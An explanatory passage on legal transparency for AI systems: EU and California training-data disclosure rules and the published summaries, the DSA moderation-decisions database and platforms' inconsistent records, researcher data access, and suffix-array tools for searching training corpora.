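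An auditor with only documentation and permission to query the model would probably not detect that it had been edited or selected from many candidates. With the training data and code, the auditor could retrain the model and would notice that an edited version was different. But retraining would not expose a selected model, because the disclosed code and data do produce it. The evidence of selection is in the thousands of discarded models, which an ordinary request for "the model" doesn't cover.

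For a one-off analysis, such as an expert's evidence in a lawsuit, Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration. The expert commits in advance to a plan stating which models to try and how to choose among them. An auditor can then use the code and data to check that the final model came from that plan. They found no such requirement in the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they reviewed, though some researchers pre-register voluntarily.

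Pre-registration would suit DNA evidence well. A laboratory could record the program version, the assumed number of contributors and the other settings before it receives the suspect's profile. An expert who already had the data could try every option privately and then register the plan that gives the most favorable result. In a civil case, a judge could require both sides' experts to file their plans before they receive the data.

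A fixed plan is less practical for models in daily use, because companies keep changing them. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions so that a court can examine the one that made the disputed decision. Old versions would also help with programs like TrueAllele. Pickett's expert could have run the same samples through the version used in the validation studies and the newer one used on the revolver, and compared the results.

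## Training data summaries and technical files required by law

Outsiders usually have to start a dispute before they can ask for a developer's records, but two recent laws require developers to describe their training data publicly. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect in January 2026. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required a public summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. The AI Act also requires much more detailed files, but only authorities can see them.

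### California's twelve items

Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, part of AB 2013, the developer of a generative AI system must post documentation about its training data on its website before making the system available to Californians. The requirement applies to systems released since 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve topics that the documentation must cover. The table lists them alongside the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all of the company's systems in under 300 words.

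| Required topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some are in the public domain |
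| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Partners provide access to some |
| Personal information | Some data "may include" it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data "may include" it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic (AI-generated) data | Yes |

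OpenAI addresses every topic but names no datasets or owners. The date of first use is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 after training it on a large crawl of the web. The date may refer only to systems that the law covers.

Shen and colleagues compared this posting with those of Google and Anthropic. Google's is similarly brief and covers services from Search to YouTube in one statement, but it states directly that some of Google's datasets include personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed and describes how it acquired and processed data. Johnston complains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic appears to have had its chatbot write the document. That matters less than whether the document is accurate and specific, and Shen and colleagues found none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

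AB 2013 sets no format. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings for the required topics, so a reader can quickly spot a missing answer. OpenAI's disclosure is written as continuous prose, which takes longer to check for omissions.

### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in 2025 to block California's AB 2013. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth, and is too vague. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

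California's lawyers reply that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. This is a good answer on trade secrets, and xAI's own posting supports it by naming only broad groups of data. But California also defends the law as a way for people to compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that defence weakens as the descriptions become more general. xAI argues that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers.

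In March 2026, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that xAI's arguments would also call into question other transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance.

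### The European template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form that developers of general-purpose models must use, including those who release their models free. They must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market. The amount of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the developer names each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of its public data of that type. If it used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it must name every dataset over 300 billion.
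- **Licensed data:** it states only whether it has licences and for what types of content, because the licensors already know the details.
- **Other private datasets:** it names those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Crawled data:** it names its crawlers, gives the period of collection, and lists the most relevant website domains.
- **User data:** it describes which of its products the data came from.
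- **Synthetic data:** it names the models that generated them, if these are on the market.

The domain list is the most useful part for an outsider. The developer ranks all the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, and lists the top 10%. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that crawled 10 million domains would list one million names, which at 20 characters each would fit in a 20-megabyte file. A newspaper could search that file on an ordinary laptop in seconds.

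A novelist's small personal website would probably be among the nine million unlisted domains. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from such a site, but this is voluntary.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the rule was also unclear about whether developers should rank domains separately for each type of content and how they should measure size. A photography site, for example, could rank near the top for images but near the bottom for text.

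A larger gap is that the list covers only pages the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so the developer only has to name it. A developer that took all its web text from Common Crawl would not have to list any domains.

### What OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for every type of data, which for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. The only dataset it named was Common Crawl. OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" for whether it has commercial licences, and instead wrote about "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives.

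OpenAI filled in the field for domain names with kinds of site, such as document-hosting services, "community and general-interest sites" and "region-specific portals", and gave no domain names. Google did much the same for its Gemma 4 model, naming sectors such as education and government. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that no provider had identified the specific websites it crawled.

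Developers may fear that a full list of their training sources would help competitors. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that such a list would reveal no real secrets, because the large developers all train on roughly the same public web and their lists would be nearly identical. This is plausible for the largest sites, though a developer might have found valuable smaller ones that its rivals missed. The risk of lawsuits is probably a stronger reason to withhold the list, since every publisher on it could use it as evidence for a claim.

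A better summary is possible. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five documents on 242 points covering how clear and complete they were and how easily people could use them. The Swiss model Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. In answer to whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". (Microsoft had not labelled the document as its AI Act summary, but its structure closely matched the template.)

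A summary can score higher in this scheme without telling an outsider more. The image generator Bria scored 87% and 95%, partly because its developer trained it only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Its summary would be of limited use to a photographer looking for one picture.

### Three questions put to the summaries

A rights holder, a private person and an auditor might each bring one question to OpenAI's two documents.

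| Question | California posting | European summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Is my novel in the training data? | No answer | No answer |
| Is my personal information in it? | "Some of our data may include" such information | No answer for web data; OpenAI may use ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless the user opts out |
| Did the developer check the data for bias? | No answer | No answer |

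Even a complete domain list would not show the novelist whether OpenAI trained on the novel. The novel may have come from a file-sharing site, and finding that site on the list would be a strong lead, but it would not show which books OpenAI took from there. The novelist needs a membership query, which neither law requires and OpenAI opposes requiring. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company's representative told California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

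The European summary is more informative about personal information, but only for OpenAI's own customers. ChatGPT users learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations and can opt out, while someone whose address appeared on a web page learns only that OpenAI tries to filter such details. Asking companies directly may not help either. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* describes requests that researchers sent to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft under California's privacy law. None of the replies addressed the question about training data.

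AB 2013 does not require developers to report any checks for bias. The European template has a field for regional or demographic characteristics, but developers need to fill it in only where the information is readily available. OpenAI wrote that its data have "substantial representation across EU official languages". An auditor concerned about Maltese cannot tell whether it makes up 1% of the text or 0.001%. A 30-line table of languages and their shares would show this, and seems unlikely to expose a trade secret.

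### Specification, enforcement and outcome

Shen and colleagues trace these failures to three gaps. One, the specification gap, is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. In California, this gap grew as the bill moved through the legislature. Lawmakers first required "a description" of the datasets, then changed this to "a high-level summary" after industry groups objected. They also allowed ranges instead of exact numbers and limited the law to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers, but some of the software that does this is not generative, so the law does not cover it.

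The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires of companies and what they do. Shen and colleagues illustrate this gap with American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department, which share responsibility for labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

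Federal law does not let consumers sue over false labels, though competitors can. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the juice maker POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later. Shen and colleagues cite the case as a successful suit, but its outcome supports their pessimism more than they suggest.

AB 2013 has similar weaknesses. It names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The state attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but the total would depend on how a court counts violations. To sue, a private party would have to show that it lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing a loss from a developer copying its work. A developer that discloses everything may also invite a copyright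 suit that costs far more than the penalty.

European enforcement is stronger. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The prospect of fines may already have led some developers to publish summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January, but Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for Gemini 3 Pro, is dated 2 July, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

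The AI Office will not check whether particular works are in the training data, so it may never discover a false answer. But it can see without any technical skill when the field for domain names lists none. If it accepts such answers, the summaries will continue to lack the most useful information in the template.

Finally, the outcome gap, which Shen and colleagues also call the impact gap, is the difference between a company disclosing something and behaving better. In their best example, after the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, some companies added sesame to their products and declared it, because this was safer than trying to keep traces out. People with sesame allergies then had fewer foods to choose from. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that its data "may be protected by copyright" is almost certainly true and protects the company against a charge of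 concealment, but it gives OpenAI no reason to change what it collects.

Food labels have sometimes worked, however. When American labels began to list trans fat in 2006, many manufacturers removed it from their products. Shoppers could compare a specific number on each packet and choose a healthier product. Users of AI have no such number, and Shen and colleagues doubt that they have real alternatives when nearly every developer trains on as much of the web as possible. They prefer disclosures written for journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else.

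### The case for summaries

Even weak summaries have some value, and they take little work to produce. The template is a six-page form, and a developer that crawls the web can count the content from each domain automatically. Outsiders can use the summaries without seeing anyone's private conversations, and nobody has to spend months negotiating access.

A common form also lets readers compare models. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, collected summaries for eleven models or model families in July 2026. He found the answers about user data particularly informative because they showed that OpenAI and Meta had trained on it, while the developers of three smaller open models had not. The ranges for training data size were much less useful, since SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was in the same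 top range as GPT-5.5.

The comparison took more work than it should have because there is no central register of summaries. Maynard found them in five formats and had to extract one from the source code of an interactive web page. The Commission could fix this with little effort by collecting every answer through the online form it has already announced it aims to provide, and publishing all the answers as one downloadable table.

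The summaries are probably most useful for making more precise requests. OpenAI identifies its crawler as GPTBot, so a website owner can search the site's visitor records for that name. A match would show that OpenAI visited the site, but not that it trained on the pages, and the search would miss any copies OpenAI took from Common Crawl.

Contradictions between disclosures can also be useful. In its European summary, OpenAI gives its crawling period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. But OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and in California it states that it began collecting data in about 2018. The explanation may be simple, such as older pages that somebody else had crawled. A lawyer who has read the summaries could ask OpenAI who collected the pages from before 2018 and which Common Crawl collections it used, questions the lawyer might not otherwise have known to ask.

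### Files that only authorities can see

The AI Act's confidential files can answer some of the questions that the public summaries leave open. For general-purpose models, Article 53 requires technical documentation that the developer must give the AI Office or national authorities on request. It covers where the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered them, and its methods for detecting bias. An authority can therefore find out whether OpenAI looked for bias, even though the public cannot. (Most developers of free, open-source models are exempt from this duty.)

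If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself and request access to it, including its source code. These rules apply now, but developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get a loan:

| Provision | Main requirement |
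|---|---|
| Article 10 | Training and test data must be sufficiently representative, and the developer must examine them for bias |
| Article 11 | A technical file describes the design, the training data and the testing, with dated and signed test reports |
| Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 18 | The developer keeps the technical file for ten years |
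| Articles 19 and 26 | The developer and the organisation using the system each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Article 74 | Authorities get full access to the documentation and datasets, and to source code if they need it and other checks have failed |

Companies do not have to follow most of these rules yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), moved the start of the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, now start on 2 August 2028. Until these duties start, authorities will have little use for their access powers over high-risk systems.

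If logs are kept for only six months, a rejected job applicant who sees a lawyer after seven may find that the record of the decision is gone, even though the general description of the system is kept for ten years. This would repeat the problem with Chinook, where the missing record was the one the officer saw. These duties also would not have preserved the conversations in the cases about deaths and injuries, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

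Neither law requires search tools, and both have few rules on format. Article 12 specifies the contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An outsider could reconstruct a mistaken identification from those fields. Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation in an "accessible language and format", but does not define that phrase. Article 74 allows remote access to datasets where appropriate, which would let an authority run its own searches.

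Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025, and European bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Standards are voluntary, but a developer that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. Delays in writing the standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The most useful standard for outsiders would define common fields, such as the time, the model version and the instructions in force, as lawyers already do for emails.

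Access alone will not be enough. Shen and colleagues think government agencies have few or no AI experts. An authority given access to an unindexed dataset of trillions of tokens could wait as long for an answer as the plaintiffs in Tremblay did. Even full access to the data and code would not reveal the selective choice of models that Chou and colleagues studied.

The AI Act doesn't give people who believe a system harmed them a right to read its technical file. But they will know that the file exists and roughly what it contains, whereas Chubbs knew less about TrueAllele's code. A European claimant could ask a court to order the developer to disclose the file under the directive on defective products, and an American claimant could request it in discovery. The developer could still object on grounds of confidentiality, but it could hardly claim the request was too vague or the file too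 expensive to find.

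## The EU's public database of content moderation decisions

Developers filled in the European template for training data largely in their own words, and often vaguely. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives companies much less room to do this. When an online platform such as Facebook or Amazon removes a post, hides a listing or suspends an account, it must send the user a "statement of reasons" and file a copy, without personal data, in a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

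In early September 2026, the European Commission's counter showed 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 per second. Platforms reported that software alone had made 43% of the recorded decisions.

### What a record contains

Small platforms can file records through a web form. Large ones use an API, which lets one program send data to another, and can submit up to 100 records at a time. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists every field and its permitted values. If any record in a batch lacks a required field or uses an unlisted value, the system rejects the whole batch. Every platform uses the same fields, whereas the parties to a lawsuit have to negotiate the fields of a load file each time.

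Two early audits examined what platforms put in the database's fields. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed 131 million records that shops, app stores, social networks and other large platforms filed over ten days in November 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that eight large social networks filed in the first 100 days.

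| Field | Required? | What the audits found |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | At least one of four | No social network reported stopping anyone's payments |
| Ground: illegal, or against the platform's terms | Yes | 99.8% against the platform's terms |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes, as free text | Google Shopping used one standard paragraph in 99.5% of its records |
| Type of content | Yes | Pinterest and LinkedIn always chose "other" |
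| Keywords describing the violation | No | Four of the eight social networks used none; YouTube's only keyword was "other" |
| Language of the content | No | Empty in about half of all records, and in all those from social networks |
| Link to the rule or law | No | Empty in 99.9% |

Platforms mostly left the optional fields empty, even when the information was easy to supply. Social networks usually know what language a post is in, because they use it to target advertising. Trujillo and colleagues presume that the networks left the language field empty simply because it was optional. As a result, a regulator could not find out from the database whether Facebook removed more posts in Greek than in Danish.

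Making a field compulsory doesn't ensure that platforms provide useful information, because the system can check that a text field is filled in but not that the text explains anything. Platforms have up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind each decision, but Facebook and Instagram used only two different sentences between them: "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence about an account. Compulsory lists have a similar weakness if they include "other" as an option.

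### Search, downloads and how long records last

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes several ways to use the records. Anyone can search the last six months of records by keyword or field and export the first 1,000 results. A dashboard charts the totals but cannot filter them by country or language. Researchers can download each day's records as a file, with or without the longest text fields, and a free software package helps process them.

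The full database takes up terabytes when uncompressed. The file for the first day held 1.8 million records and took up 1.8 gigabytes uncompressed, or about one kilobyte per record. At that size, the latest six months of records would fill 3.8 terabytes. But a journalist can answer simple questions on the dashboard without downloading the data, and access doesn't require a lawsuit, a protective order or a visit to a secured room in San Francisco.

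The European Commission has published conflicting periods for how long the daily files will stay available. Under its *Data Retention Policy* (2024), they move to an internal archive after 18 months, while the dashboard keeps totals for five years. Its *Explore Data Overview* gives five years for downloads too, and in August 2026 the download page still listed every day since the launch. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) used 1.58 billion records from the eight months around the European election of June 2024. If the Commission had followed its written policy, nobody could have downloaded the election records to check that study after the end of 2025.

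### What outsiders learned

Much of the moderation recorded in the database has nothing to do with social media. Google Shopping filed 52% of the records that Kaushal and colleagues examined, and the most common reason it gave, in 37% of its records, was promotional text over a product photo. Roughly a fifth of all the records in the sample therefore concerned advertising text on product photos, so the total number of records can be misleading as a measure of censorship.

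The records also show how differently platforms moderate content. LinkedIn made fewer decisions at weekends, which fits its heavy use of human moderators. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs studied 156 million records from the first two months and found that most moderation was automated, with X as the main exception. Trujillo and colleagues point out a weakness in that study's statistical model of automation, which pooled all the platforms. TikTok supplied over 60% of the data, so the model largely describes TikTok.

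An analyst can use the database's fields to find how many decisions TikTok's software made without a human in the second half of 2025, by selecting TikTok's records for those months and counting the ones marked "fully automated". *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that 91% of the 169 million records were fully automated, or about 154 million decisions.

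Analysts cannot use the database to find out how many of those 154 million decisions were wrong. It does not include the moderated posts, so they cannot compare a post with the rule it supposedly broke. It also has no field for appeals. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, but the database does not show which ones, so analysts cannot tell whether platforms reverse automated decisions more often than human ones.

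A field for reversals would be useful and easy to add, but it would miss every wrong decision that nobody appealed. A better approach would be for independent reviewers to read a random sample of the removed posts. If 50 out of 1,000 had broken no rule, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points.

### Checking the records against the platforms' own reports

The Act also requires platforms to publish regular reports with totals. Outsiders can compare these totals with the database, and in 2023 the two matched poorly. Facebook reported that it had removed 94% of violating content automatically, but it marked none of its database records as fully automated. The mismatch may come from different definitions of "automated", since Meta, Facebook's owner, has people check the software's accuracy from time to time.

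X's records are harder to explain. X reported in all 466,000 that it had used no automation and had acted on the day the content appeared. But in its own report, which covered 54 days, X described about two million actions against accounts, 74% of them automated.

Until recently, each platform chose its own format for its transparency reports, so researchers had to compare them by hand. The European Commission then required a common machine-readable template with the same categories as the database. Platforms published the first harmonised reports in early 2026, and the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) described the matching categories as a way to find inconsistencies at scale.

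The 2026 study by Trujillo and colleagues did that with 630 million records from the same eight networks. The table compares the two counts of actions that platforms took on their own initiative between July and December 2025 for breaches of their terms. The two counts should roughly match.

| Platform | Records in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
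| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, advertisements | 49.0 million | 48.3 million |
| YouTube, everything else | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Part of the difference may be legitimate. The Act does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam). Manipulation and spam made up 95% of the account actions in X's 2023 report. A platform may also label the same action differently in the database and in its own report. Snapchat attributed 1.8 million records to complaints from users and others, but counted only about 3,000 such actions in its report. Even if all of Snapchat's 2.45 million records belonged in the first column, they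 would cover only an eighth of the actions it reported.

Agreement between the two counts doesn't prove that either is right. Facebook's totals are within 7% of each other, but it marked no record as fully automated while reporting extensive automation. X again claimed that people had handled nearly every case on the day the content appeared. These records passed the database's automatic checks because "not automated" is a permitted value. A shared format lets outsiders count records and notice contradictions, but it doesn't ensure that the records are accurate.

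In the new reports, platforms must give the precision and recall of their moderation software. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content. Taken literally, that figure means the software found about one in every 670 items that broke the rules. YouTube may have calculated something else, and readers can't use the figure without knowing how it estimated the number of missed items.

Nobody can spot a missing record from the database alone. Record identifiers have to be unique but not consecutive, so a missing record leaves no gap in the numbering. If platforms also put the identifier on the notice they send to the affected user, a thousand volunteers could look up their own notices and count how many had no matching record.

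### Changes to the fields

The Commission revised the list of categories in July 2025, when it aligned the database with the new reports. In 2023, the most common category on five of the eight social networks was "scope of platform service", a vague label that covered everything from nudity to language requirements. The Commission replaced it with "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is hardly more specific and was the most reported violation in September 2026.

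The revision also removed the category for pornography and sexualised content. The nearest equivalents are now optional keywords such as "adult sexual material", so platforms can omit information they previously had to give. The language field is still optional. The list of content types still lacks "account", although more than three quarters of Meta's records in late 2025 had the type "other" and concerned accounts.

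Trujillo and colleagues (2026) recommend defining automation more clearly and automatically validating the reports before publication. As part of that validation, the Commission could compare the number of actions a platform reports with the number of records it files. A platform that reported 30 million actions but filed 170,000 records would then have to explain the difference immediately, rather than after academics found it.

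### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the Act lets researchers request data that the database leaves out. It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, in their own country or in the one where the company has its EU base. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to children or elections.

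If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would create serious security problems or expose confidential information. For sensitive data, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, similar to the inspection environments in the OpenAI cases. Preferably, an independent organisation should run this environment, given the dispute over who erased the newspapers' searches.

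Applications opened in October 2025, and demand was high. Ireland's media regulator, which oversees the services of 15 of the 25 companies then covered, surveyed interested researchers the month before. According to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 of them planned 602 requests in total for the first year.

The early evidence is mostly about obstacles. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither the Act nor its detailed rules define "data", and that companies take the word to mean anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. A researcher who asks for removed posts might therefore receive a table of counts. Article 40 also has a simpler provision that gives researchers access to public data. The Commission found X in breach of that provision, according to the law journal eucrim.

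Article 40 may soon apply to conversations with AI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the duties begin four months after designation. A researcher studying self-harm could then ask for a de-identified sample of relevant conversations. OpenAI may object that the designation covers only ChatGPT's search functions, or that whole conversations are not the kind of data the Act means. The designation does not bring ChatGPT into the public database, because search engines do not have to file records there.

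### From moderation decisions to conversations

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content, but notes that it was designed only for content moderation. Fixed fields suit moderation because each decision has a date, an outcome and a short list of possible reasons. But a chatbot conversation may run to thousands of messages, and whether an answer was harmful can depend on what the user wrote weeks earlier.

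Fixed fields would work better for the decisions that AI companies make about their users. If OpenAI had filed a record like those in the EU database when it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025, the public could have seen when it closed an account, for what category of violation, and whether a person made the decision. Researchers could have counted such bans and compared companies. But they would not have learned what she wrote, whether reviewers recommended calling the police, or that she opened a second account.

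An AI company could publish a table of these decisions and let vetted researchers read a random sample of the conversations behind them. The researchers could estimate how often the table was wrong. They would also need a sample of conversations that led to no decision, to find cases where the company should have acted but did not.

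## Searchable training data and the list of books in the Anthropic settlement

The EU's database of moderation decisions is easy to query because every record has the same fields. Training data are mostly running text, so outsiders have to search the words themselves. This is very slow without an index, as the plaintiffs in Tremblay found. Some developers publish their training data, and researchers have built indexes that can find a phrase among trillions of words in less than a second.

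### How a suffix array finds a phrase

Several of these indexes rely on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the words that start there. Take the nine-word text "the mayor sold the ferry and the mayor left". Starting at each word in turn and reading to the end gives nine passages, or suffixes. Sorted alphabetically, they are:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
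|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the mayor left |
| 2 | 5 | ferry and the mayor left |
| 3 | 9 | left |
| 4 | 8 | mayor left |
| 5 | 2 | mayor sold the ferry and the mayor left |
| 6 | 3 | sold the ferry and the mayor left |
| 7 | 4 | the ferry and the mayor left |
| 8 | 7 | the mayor left |
| 9 | 1 | the mayor sold the ferry and the mayor left |

The suffix array is the middle column: 6, 5, 9, 8, 2, 3, 4, 7, 1. To count "the mayor", the computer looks for the rows that begin with those words. Sorting has put these rows next to each other. They are rows 8 and 9, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 7 and 1.

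To find a phrase, the computer checks the middle row of the table, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Doubling the length of the text adds one step, so searching a trillion words takes about 40 steps.

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed some of the largest open datasets with suffix arrays. Each token takes two bytes, and its entry in the suffix array takes another five. The index for RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, filled about 10 terabytes of disk and took two days to build on one large machine. Counting the occurrences of a phrase then took about 20 milliseconds, whether the phrase had two tokens or 1,000.

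Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made the index much smaller by storing only one in 32 entries of the suffix array, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which the software can compute the rest. Computing the missing entries makes searches slower. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus instead used Elasticsearch, a search program that many businesses run, as Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) describe in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*.

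| | Infini-gram | Infini-gram mini | Apertus index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text indexed | 5 trillion tokens | 46 terabytes | 8.6 trillion tokens |
| Size of index | 3.5 times the tokenised data | 0.44 times the text | 1.1 to 2.8 times the data |
| Cost of building it | 2 days on one machine for 1.4 trillion tokens | 50 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 75 | Under 0.1% of the computing used to train the model |
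| Time to count a phrase | About 0.02 seconds | Up to 0.4 seconds for 10 characters, 5 to 25 seconds for 1,000 | Longer for longer phrases |
| What counts as a match | The same tokens | The same characters, including capitals | The same words, ignoring capitals and accents, with gaps if the user allows them |

Anyone can use infini-gram mini online. In an example from its guide for programmers, *API Endpoint*, a search of Common Crawl's January 2025 collection found "University of Washington" 893,632 times in about half a second. A newspaper could already use such a search to look into whether OpenAI had its articles, because OpenAI named Common Crawl in its public summary for GPT-6 Astra. If the articles are in Common Crawl, OpenAI may well have had them, but the search would not show which collections OpenAI used or whether it filtered the articles out.

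### From an answer back to the training data

A suffix array lets people search for phrases they already have in mind. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) introduced OLMoTrace, which starts from a model's answer instead. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data. The training data for the largest model in the paper contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

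1. The software finds the longest passage starting at each word of the answer that also appears in the training data. It drops passages that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the passages that are longest and contain the rarest words, up to about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
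4. It merges overlapping passages, and combines extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the model's answer, and highlights the matching passages.

In the first step, the software looks up the whole rest of the answer at once, because trying every possible length would be slow. Suppose an answer contains "the mayor sold the house". This isn't in the nine-word text, but in the sorted table it would come directly after row 9, "the mayor sold the ferry", which has the same first four words. The longest match is always next to the place where the missing text would go, so one lookup is enough.

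The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds in tests on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. A user with no technical skill can click on a highlighted passage to read the documents that contain it, often with the address of the original web page.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the words are in the indexed data. That may be enough for an author to show that a developer copied a book into its training data. But it doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of the model's answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

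Many OLMoTrace matches are coincidences. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked a newer Olmo model to write a short biography of him. The biography contained false claims that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. None of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted were about Willison. For example, it matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about somebody else. In Ai2's own tests, another language model rated only 55% of the top five documents as relevant.

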